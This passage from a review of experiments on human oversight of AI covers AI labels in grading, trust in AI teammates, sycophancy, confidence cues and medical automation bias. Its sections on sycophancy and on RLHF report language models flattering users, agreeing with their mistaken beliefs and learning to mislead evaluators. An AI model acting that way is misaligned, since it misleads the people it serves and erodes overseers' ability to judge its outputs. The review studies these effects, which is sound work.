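The label's effect on harsh marks looked larger in some groups than in others. It was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. The estimates for men (0.39) and women (0.26) did not differ significantly.

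The results don't show that young, well-educated enthusiasts make the worst reviewers, though the paper's summary comes close to that conclusion. An effect can reach significance in one group and miss it in another without any real difference between the groups, and the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age. The division by technological skill is also odd. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so the "low" group may include many people who thought themselves quite skilled.

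### Did the teachers think the AI was more able?

After entering a mark, each teacher rated the colleague or AI on its intent, ability, reasoning, responsibility and fairness. Goulas and colleagues used the ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For ability, the calculation is

*indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on rated ability) × (effect of rated ability on the gap)*

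For harsh marks, the result was 0.218 points, about 73% of the label's total effect. Responsibility accounted for 0.143 points, or 47%. The two shares add up to 120%, so they must overlap, as expected, since teachers who rated the grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others. The paper's interpretation is that teachers saw the AI as more able and therefore let its harsh mark stand.

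That does not fit well with another of its results, that teachers in both scenarios rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average. If the label lowered rated ability, the first factor in the formula is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second factor is negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought more highly of the grader left smaller errors, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could in principle make the first factor positive, but random assignment should have left little to adjust for.

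Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but by a smaller margin when its mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness itself makes a marker seem competent. This might help explain why the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones, but not why teachers would defer more to an AI than to a colleague they considered more able.

The ratings may also be a result of the marks, because teachers marked first and rated the source afterwards. This order kept the rating questions from influencing the marking, but a teacher who had just left a mark of 5 in place had a reason to rate its source favourably, since a poor rating would reflect badly on her own decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and propose a better test, in which researchers would vary signs of ability, such as a track record, and see whether the marks change. Until someone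 runs that test, the evidence that the label affects harsh marks is much stronger than the evidence for any account of what the teachers were thinking.

### The same teammate under two labels

Experiments on teamwork use the same method but mostly measure trust. The simplest, *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine working at a publishing company with four specialists organising a book tour. Partway through the project, the team's data analyst left. Everyone read the same profile of the replacement, except that it described either a "data analyst" or a "data analyst AI agent".

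Participants considered the AI less trustworthy and reported less affective trust in it, meaning trust that rests on care and emotional closeness. The label made no measurable difference to cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, or to participants' choices about how the team should handle two situations, including a late change to the tour. Because the project was imaginary, these choices are weak evidence about behaviour, but they suggest that a label can change how people feel about a source without changing what they do.

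The same researchers then studied people working together in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), in which 247 pairs planned a fitness app by text chat. Each pair had a designer and a software developer, who each had information the other lacked and could earn more by combining it. In some pairs, the designer believed the developer was an AI, but a student was playing the part, a method called Wizard of Oz. Developers in both conditions practised the same rules for writing messages, such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotions.

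Designers rated a supposed AI 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale of perceived trustworthiness, and lower ratings predicted lower trust. Perceived similarity to the designer also predicted trust, but the AI label did not significantly reduce that similarity. This goes against the idea that people distrust an AI because it belongs to a different group. The pairs performed equally well under both labels.

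Even the small difference in trustworthiness depends on the statistical model, since the paper's simple correlation between the label and perceived trustworthiness is almost zero (0.01). The pattern of trust also reversed from the book-tour scenario, where the AI label had lowered affective trust and left cognitive trust unchanged. This time, cognitive trust was lower under the AI label (3.95 against 4.25) and affective trust was about the same. A general theory that people can trust an AI cognitively but not affectively would have to explain both results.

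The live chat introduced another difference between the conditions, because developers who played an AI knew they were doing so. They rated their partner as less trustworthy and less similar to themselves than other developers did, although the partner was a human designer in every pair. Playing the part evidently affected them and may have changed how they wrote, so the designers may have been responding partly to different messages and not only to a different label.

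A second experiment, with 106 teams of three, found no significant effect of the label on trust in the developer or in the team as a whole. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that the label's effect may change when humans are in the majority. The experiment may instead have been too small to detect an effect. The other two members' affective trust in the developer was 0.23 points lower under the AI label, about twice the difference in the larger study, but with fewer teams this was not significant.

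The researchers used human actors because AI systems at the time could not hold a natural conversation. Participants who now talk to chatbots every day may expect something different from "an AI team member", so the size and direction of these effects may have changed.

### Robots that resemble their co-workers

If people trust those who resemble them, a machine might earn trust by imitating its user. *Trusting and Working with Robots* (You and Robert, 2024) tested this with 347 American warehouse workers. Each worker watched a video of a future co-worker, either a human whose face stayed hidden or a wheeled robot, moving loads. The robot had a male or female voice and was called "RX-01 David" or "RX-01 Jessica", so its gender either matched the worker's or differed from it.

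The worker also answered five questions about how she liked to work. After each answer, the co-worker said it had chosen the same option or the other one. The software produced these replies by copying or reversing her choice, so the matching answers contained no information about how well the co-worker did the job.

On average, participants trusted the robot slightly more than the human, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, though the difference may have been due to chance. Similarity had a larger effect, which depended on whether the co-worker was a robot or a human.

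| Difference from the participant | Change in trust in a human | Change in trust in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Other gender | +0.21 (not significant) | −0.18 |
| Other work style | −0.77 | −0.37 |

You and Robert describe the gender result as a stronger negative effect for robots, but the estimate for humans was not negative. The work-style result is clearer. Disagreement lowered trust in a human co-worker about twice as much as it lowered trust in a robot. Their explanation is that people see a robot as having less of a mind, so they attribute its preferences to its programmer and hold them against the robot less.

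A second experiment, with 422 people who had worked in warehouses, tested personality instead of work style. The co-worker matched or contradicted the participant on seven of eight statements about being outgoing. Perceived gender difference again affected trust in a robot more than trust in a human. But a difference in personality did not affect trust in robots significantly less than trust in humans, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it did. You and Robert suggest that being outgoing matters less in a warehouse than how a person works, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. Only one of the two experiments supports the claim that robots lose less trust than humans for being different.

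Both studies measured trust before participants had worked with the robot, and participants never had to accept or reject anything it did. Still, the studies confirm that an invented similarity can raise trust in a machine. You and Robert recommend that organisations consider building employee-specific characteristics into robots to win acceptance. In an oversight task, the same technique could make people accept more outputs without making the outputs more accurate.

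### Aversion and appreciation

These experiments don't show a general preference for people or for machines, and neither does the older literature, which has a name for each preference. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja's review of trust in human and machine teammates, summarises the five experiments, which had over 2,000 participants. The tasks were to forecast how well graduate students would do and how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm's on the first task and 90% to 97% more on the second. People who had watched the algorithm at work still tended to choose the human forecaster, even when they had seen the human do worse.

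Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They gave people the same numerical advice, for example on how popular a song would become, and lay people moved further towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement, and among people with expertise in forecasting. The professionals who discounted the algorithm's advice were less accurate as a result.

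Differences in design explain much of the disagreement. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas those in *Algorithm appreciation* had only its label and its advice. The alternative to the algorithm also differed. In most of the aversion experiments it was the participant's own forecast, and people tend to favour their own judgement over anyone else's advice. The same person can prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's, prefer her own opinion to both, and lose confidence in the machine after first seeing it make a mistake.

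A mistake reduces trust in a machine more than trust in a person, and Dreslin and Baweja suggest this may be because people expect a computer always to be right but know that their peers make errors and can try to improve. That would fit trust that starts high and then falls sharply, but trust does not always start high. In a study by Yu and colleagues (2019), which Dreslin and Baweja also review, 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of an automatic quality monitor. The participants at first trusted the monitor less than its accuracy justified, and their trust came closer to the right level with practice.

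The type of task matters too. Goulas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred AI advice on tasks that seemed to need expertise, consistency or objectivity, and Georganta and Ulfert cite work in which people favoured humans for tasks that seemed to need human skills. In the Greek experiment, the AI's estimated influence on marks was highest in the humanities, where these findings suggest it should have been lowest. Goulas and colleagues think vaguer marking criteria left more room for the AI's influence, but the subgroup evidence is too weak to settle the question.

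Studies can also reach opposite conclusions because they measure different things. The Greek teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, which looks like aversion, but they left more of a harsh error in place when they thought the AI had made it, which looks like appreciation. A researcher who had only their questionnaire answers would have expected them to check the AI more strictly. Their experience, 20 years on average, did not prevent this, although professionals in the 2019 study resisted algorithmic advice.

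Recent work has not produced a single average effect to replace the two old ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people are sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated", even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them, because they assume that AI did everything. This is clear aversion, two years before the Greek result. Judging headlines is a different task from judging marks, and people picture different machines when they read "AI" in each. Predicting how the label will affect a particular group of reviewers requires knowing at least what they expect of such a system, whether they have seen it fail, and whose judgement would replace it.

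### Cue use without cue validity

Label experiments are convincing because they attach both labels to the same advice, but this also limits them. An AI label may go with better or worse advice outside the laboratory, but in these experiments it is unrelated to the advice's quality. The results therefore measure how much people use the label and cannot show whether they are right to use it.

Suppose that in one school 30% of colleagues' harsh marks are wrong, compared with 10% of the AI's. A teacher with no time to check both equally would be right to question her colleagues more. If the percentages were reversed in another school, the same habit would hurt students. The Greek experiment would give the same 0.30 points in both schools.

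In that experiment, however, the list of correct answers determined the mark, so even a teacher with good reason to trust grading software should have entered 8. The teamwork experiments had no such standard, so we can't tell from their results whether a designer who trusted a supposed AI a little less than a human was prejudiced or had correctly judged that the chatbots she knew were poor at planning apps.

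Researchers can learn more by varying how well a machine performs. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) kept the appearance of two robots constant and changed their behaviour. Twenty-two people searched a mock fire scene for gas leaks with the robots, and for half of them the robots stopped responding for three minutes. Those people trusted the robots significantly less afterwards than the other half did. The study is small, but trust clearly depended on the robots' behaviour as well as their identity.

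Other experiments change appearance and reliability together. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse. An experiment that changed only the adviser's label, at one level of reliability, could not have shown this. A human-like design may therefore make a reviewer slower to notice that a system has become less accurate.

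Even in these studies, the researchers decide how reliable each adviser will be. In a real school, whether an AI label predicts a correct mark depends on how accurate the school's software and teachers are, and the school would have to check a sample of marks from both to find out.

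## Experiments on agreement, confidence and polish as signs of a right answer

Some cues vary from one AI output to the next, such as whether the answer agrees with what the reviewer already thought, how confident it sounds and how long it is, whereas a label such as "AI" stays the same. A cue that varies can help the reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones, provided it appears more often on the right ones. Many experiments, however, measure only how strongly people respond to the cue.

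### Agreement with the reviewer

A reviewer who never learns whether an AI was right can still see how often its answers match her own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use this agreement as a substitute for accuracy. They asked 301 crowd workers to read descriptions of speed dates and predict whether one person wanted to see the other again. Each worker judged 30 dates in the two-step design without being told which answers were right.

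For the first 20 dates, the researchers chose cases on which at least 80% of people in a pilot study had given the same answer and most had felt sure of it. They set the model's predictions by hand so that they matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, depending on the worker's group. All three models were right on 14 of the 20. People found the last ten dates hard, and the three models made identical predictions on them.

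Workers whose model had agreed with them more often were more willing to switch to its answers on the last ten dates. The groups with the least and the most agreement differed by about half a standard deviation, and the trend was the same whether the model's predictions were right or wrong. Workers also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable when it had agreed with them more often, although all three models were equally accurate.

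The majority had been wrong on six of the first 20 dates. The model that always agreed made the same six mistakes, while the one that agreed least got those six right but was wrong on six others. Workers therefore relied least on the model that could have corrected most of their mistakes.

Agreement is not always such a poor guide. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, the AI does so with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

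*agreement rate = pr + (1−p)(1−r) = (1−p) + r(2p−1)*

A more accurate AI will agree more often with a reviewer who does better than chance, but only slightly. If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, each ten-point rise in the AI's accuracy adds four points of agreement. In the hotel-review task, where people were right about 55% of the time, it would add one point. A reviewer would need far more than 20 cases to notice either change.

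Agreement is more useful for judging a single answer, if the errors are independent. In the table, the reviewer is assumed to be right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 80.

| | Independent errors | The AI errs only where she errs too |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they agree | 62 | 90 |
| AI right when they agree | 56 of 62 (90%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Cases in which they disagree | 38 | 10 |
| AI right when they disagree | 24 of 38 (63%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

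If the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's, agreement raises the chance that the AI is right from 80% to 90%, and she should spend her time on the disagreements. If the AI shares her errors, agreement slightly lowers that chance, and she is wrong whenever they disagree. She would also agree much more often with the AI that shares her errors, and might well think it the better system. Most real systems probably fall in between, since people and AI often find the same cases hard.

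In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) had 305 people guess from photographs whether someone was over 21, predict whether defendants would reoffend, or predict the outcome of speed dates. They then made equally accurate decision aids that erred on the questions most people got wrong, on the questions most people got right, or at random. Another 596 people each answered 50 questions with one of these aids and got feedback after each of the first 25.

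Participants thought the human-like aids were about six percentage points more accurate than the aids with the opposite errors. When an aid contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were human-like and 26% if they were the opposite. But the human-like aids contradicted participants less often, in about 26% of cases compared with 57%, so they led to fewer changed answers overall.

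The gap between 43% and 26% doesn't measure trust in the aid alone, because the aids contradicted people on different questions. An aid with the opposite errors gives its wrong advice on the easiest questions, such as the age of an obviously middle-aged man, so people have good reason to reject that advice. Lu and Yin's experiment avoided this problem by making the last ten predictions identical. The regression estimates for right and wrong advice show how much the kind of error mattered.

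| Where the aid's errors fall | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Where most people err | 47% | 34% |
| At random | 37% | 21% |
| Where most people are right | 36% | 12% |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that varying an aid's similarity to people helps them distinguish good advice from bad. But their estimates suggest that people distinguished the two best when the aid was least like them. The gap between the two rates is nearly twice as wide for the aids with the opposite errors as for the human-like ones. This is probably because people can spot an error on a question they find easy, but not on one they would have got wrong themselves. Final accuracy was also slightly higher with the dissimilar aids, although that difference only just reached significance.

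People can stop judging a model by how often it agrees with them once they learn how accurate it is. Lu and Yin ran a second experiment with 466 new workers, who learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. That figure influenced how much they relied on the model, and past agreement no longer had a measurable effect. But many reviewers never get such a figure. A college, for example, never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

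### Answers that adapt to the user

An AI's answer is also not independent of the reviewer's when the AI has seen the reviewer's opinion. Language models often give answers that fit what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests of seven model families by Wang and colleagues. When a prompt contained a mistaken opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In the extreme case, an AI that always repeats the user's answer always agrees with her and is right exactly as often as she is.

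Evidence that agrees with a person's guess can mislead her even if she has no bias towards her own ideas. Suppose she sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. She tells a chatbot that her guess is the first rule, and it offers another example, 8-10-12.

If one in ten triples of even numbers rises by two, this example is ten times as likely under her rule as under the broader one. If she believes the chatbot picks examples at random from those that fit the true rule, she should raise her confidence from 50% to 91%, and then to 99% after a second such example. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess and would have done so whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence of which rule is true. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that the average belief in a large population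 of such users stays the same, while each user becomes surer of her own guess.

In an experiment with 557 people and GPT-5.1, each participant guessed the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, then guessed again after each of two further examples from the chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
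| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction about examples, but told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot had the lowest rate of discovery, and it inflated their confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. The version told to flatter did no worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the tone. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone.

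Flattering replies can also affect people's judgement of their own behaviour. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people imagined themselves in disputes, in the role of someone a crowd had judged to be in the wrong. Those who read an AI reply that took their side rated themselves as more in the right than those who read a reply that agreed with the crowd. A second experiment, in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI, had a similar result. These experiments are only indirect evidence about accuracy, because a crowd's verdict on a quarrel is a weaker standard than a known right answer.

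In the largest experiment, by contrast, people answered more accurately with help from a chatbot that tended to favour their own view. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then decided, either without help or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. On questions with a right answer, participants who talked to this chatbot were still 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those who had no help.

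They also moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that it would grow. The gap shrank less when the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, so the slant did influence people. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot's answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant.

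The two sets of results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with having no help, whereas Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one that gave unbiased examples. Slanted advice can be better than none but worse than impartial advice. In either case, a reviewer learns little from an AI's agreement if she has already told it what she thinks, and more if she asks for its answer first.

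### Confidence and length

A reviewer may also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it computes for each answer. Participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, read questions with the model's answers and explanations. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

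The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
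| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but participants got little of that information from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The scores might therefore differ for an ordinary mix of questions, and these models are several generations old.

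A second experiment, with 179 people, separated the effects of wording and length. The researchers prompted the models to present each answer in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty in the wording (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the wording did not indicate whether the answer was right. Participants were still much more confident when an answer began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure".

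They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer. But the extra text raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and they were no better at telling the two apart with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

Confident wording is more promising than length, because it can be a valid cue if it matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only responses to explanations whose wording matched that confidence, participants were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate.

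The participants' attempts to overrule the models on the multiple-choice questions help explain this. Across those experiments, the answers they rejected were right only 39% of the time, compared with about half of all the models' answers, so they did pick out some of the weaker ones. But their replacements were right just 33% of the time, so rejecting an answer lowered accuracy on average.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident on open questions. Smaller models often expressed 80% to 100% confidence in wrong answers.

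An overconfident model's stated confidence can still help a reviewer decide what to check. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time and 80% confidence in answers that are right half the time. Both figures are too high, but a reviewer should still check the answers marked 80% first. If the model states 95% confidence in every answer, the figure doesn't help her choose which to check. Because calibration differs so much between models, she also can't assume that "fairly sure" means the same thing after her employer switches models.

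### Reasoning, contradictions and citations

An explanation helps a reader judge an answer if wrong answers come with reasoning she can recognise as worse, but often she can't tell the difference. In an experiment from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an AI system. They rated its justifications about the same whether its answer was right or wrong. When its explanations were inconsistent, participants were less confident in their final answers, but no more or less accurate.

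Contradictions may be more useful when people draw them out by asking questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss hard two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had correctly answered three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

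After the conversation, participants moved towards the model's original answer even when it was wrong, but they moved further when it was right. The average shift corresponds to multiplying the odds they gave that answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the participant's final answer was right. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. This suggests that inconsistency under questioning can expose an error. But the researchers read only the successes, and they would also need to know how often the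 model contradicted itself when its original answer was right to judge how valid the cue is. Overall, participants finished with 71% of answers correct, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers.

A reviewer who opens a cited source and finds the claim in it has some evidence that the answer is right. If she only notices that the answer has five citations, she is judging it by its appearance, and the number helps only if wrong answers tend to have fewer. The same applies to visible reasoning, since she can check the steps or just be reassured that they are there.

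### What training on approval does to the cues

Developers commonly train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward only the qualities they notice. If right answers tend to be better written, raters who can't check the facts will favour good writing, and training will improve the writing of wrong answers as well.

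Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones both before and after such training, and a rater approves every answer that looks polished.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that look polished, of 60 | 42 | 57 |
| Wrong answers that look polished, of 40 | 12 | 36 |
| Answers the rater approves, of 100 | 54 | 93 |
| Chance that a polished answer is right | 78% | 61% |

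Approval rises by 39 points, although no more of the answers are right. Polish was a useful cue before training, but afterwards a polished answer is hardly more likely to be right than any other. The rater's habit hasn't changed, but she now approves 90% of the wrong answers, up from 30%.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training increased human approval but did not necessarily make answers more correct, and that evaluators became worse at judging them. On question answering, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward designed for the task and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators also accepted a substantially larger share of wrong outputs.

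The same paper points to the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause. When models trained on a more accurate reward were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. A developer who can check answers, for example by running a program against reliable tests, can reward correctness directly and depend less on what raters find convincing.

Commercial pressure may not make models more and more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. However, Batista and Griffiths cite earlier studies in which people rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. If so, the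 lack of an upward trend is only mildly reassuring, because training on approval may already have made models as flattering as users like.

Length, an assured tone and praise are weak signs of a right answer because a model can produce them just as easily for a wrong one. Stated confidence is informative when it tracks the model's internal confidence, and sources and reasoning are informative when the reviewer checks them. Agreement between the AI and the reviewer can also be informative if the AI hasn't seen her opinion and doesn't share her errors.

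Training on approval could make even that kind of agreement a weaker sign of a right answer. Raters who hold a common misconception will tend to mark down right answers that contradict it, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to repeat the misconception. It would then agree more often with reviewers who share the misconception, without being right more often.

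## Experiments that measure reviewers' accuracy against a known answer

To measure whether reviewers end up right, and not just whether they follow the AI, researchers choose cases whose answers they already know, such as tissue images in which an expert has checked the label on every cell. Reviewers judge the cases with and without AI help. Researchers then compare the results separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, to measure how much good advice helps and how much bad advice harms.

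### Right answers that bad advice overturns

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

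With AI, the experts' average error in estimating the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when a ten-second countdown was running.

The researchers measured harm by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, the expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction lay. Another 29 estimates moved from the wrong side to the correct side after correct advice. The average estimate still became more accurate. This can happen because a change from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% improves the average without crossing the 25% line, while a change from 27% to 23% barely affects the average but can change which test a patient gets.

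The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how persuasive wrong advice was. Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI caused errors that would not have occurred without it, which is likely for some of the 38 but not established for all. The AI round always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

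Experts changed a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These errors were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4. But with only 19 cases in each condition, that 8-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Rosbach and colleagues have better evidence that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the prediction and 1 means adopting it, the experts' average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

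Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment at greater length in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They found that experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate, which is about right for an independent and equally accurate adviser. But the experts moved towards the prediction whether it improved their estimate or made it worse, though those with more years of experience moved less.

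Some right answers also became wrong in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, an experiment in which physicians classified fatty deposits in the neck arteries from written reports, with and without a language model. With the model DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it, mostly in cases on the border between two categories. This figure and the 7% are hard to compare, because both depend on how often the AI was wrong. If an AI errs in 3% of cases, its errors can turn at most 3% of answers from right to wrong, even if reviewers always defer to it.

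### Right advice that experts refuse

Experts can also gain little accuracy from an AI that is better than they are. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed the severe condition 20.6% of the time. The AI flagged every severe case, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help. Most of the errors involved a less obvious form of the condition, and they persisted even when the AI suggested the right diagnosis. The cardiologists read faster and more consistently with the AI, so measuring only speed and consistency would have missed these errors.

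Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes similar results from Moehring's study of radiologists. The radiologists changed their assessments in response to a capable AI, but they gave it too little weight relative to their own judgement, and their accuracy did not measurably improve. They also treated its output as independent evidence, though it often rested on the same information as their own assessments. This double-counting made performance worse when the AI was uncertain. A reviewer can therefore give an AI too little weight on average and still become too confident when it agrees with her.

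### Whether reviewers notice a system getting worse

Calibration requires people to defer less when a system becomes less reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do this. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

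Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others classified each recording themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

| Average across both groups | First ten recordings (AI 90% right) | Last ten recordings (AI 0% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 81% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in the final answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |

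On the first ten recordings, participants with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. On the other 30, their answers were more accurate than the AI's, but less accurate than the initial answers that some participants gave before seeing the AI's. The accuracy of those initial answers did not change significantly over the session, which suggests that the AI's advice, rather than harder recordings, lowered the final scores.

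Because the task was yes-or-no, the 58% accuracy in the last block means that participants still accepted 42% of the answers from an AI that was always wrong. Those who saw the AI's answer first accepted 35%, and those who judged first accepted 48%, about the same as chance. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help, but the 12.5-point gap in this block is weak evidence that it did harm and no sign that it helped. The effect of judging first did differ significantly across the four blocks, but by a rough calculation the gap in the last one has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

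The participants who judged first also became less confident in their own first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors doubted themselves instead of the AI. This was reasonable at first, given what they had read about the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on her own, and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should think the AI is eight times as likely to be right as she is (0.96 × 0.25 compared with 0.04 × 0.75).

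She never learned which answers were correct, but she could have noticed how often the AI contradicted her. For the same doctor, the expected number of disagreements in every ten recordings is:

| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten |
|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 |
| 90% | 3.0 |
| 60% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 7.5 |

A rise from three disagreements to four or five could easily be chance or a run of hard recordings, but a rise to seven or eight should have made a reviewer suspicious. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted, and 37.5% reported one when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

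The four blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block's results hard to explain. A real system might also decline more slowly or only for some patients, which would be harder to spot from disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the monitoring, because they can compare far more cases than one doctor sees.

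### Early success and later checking

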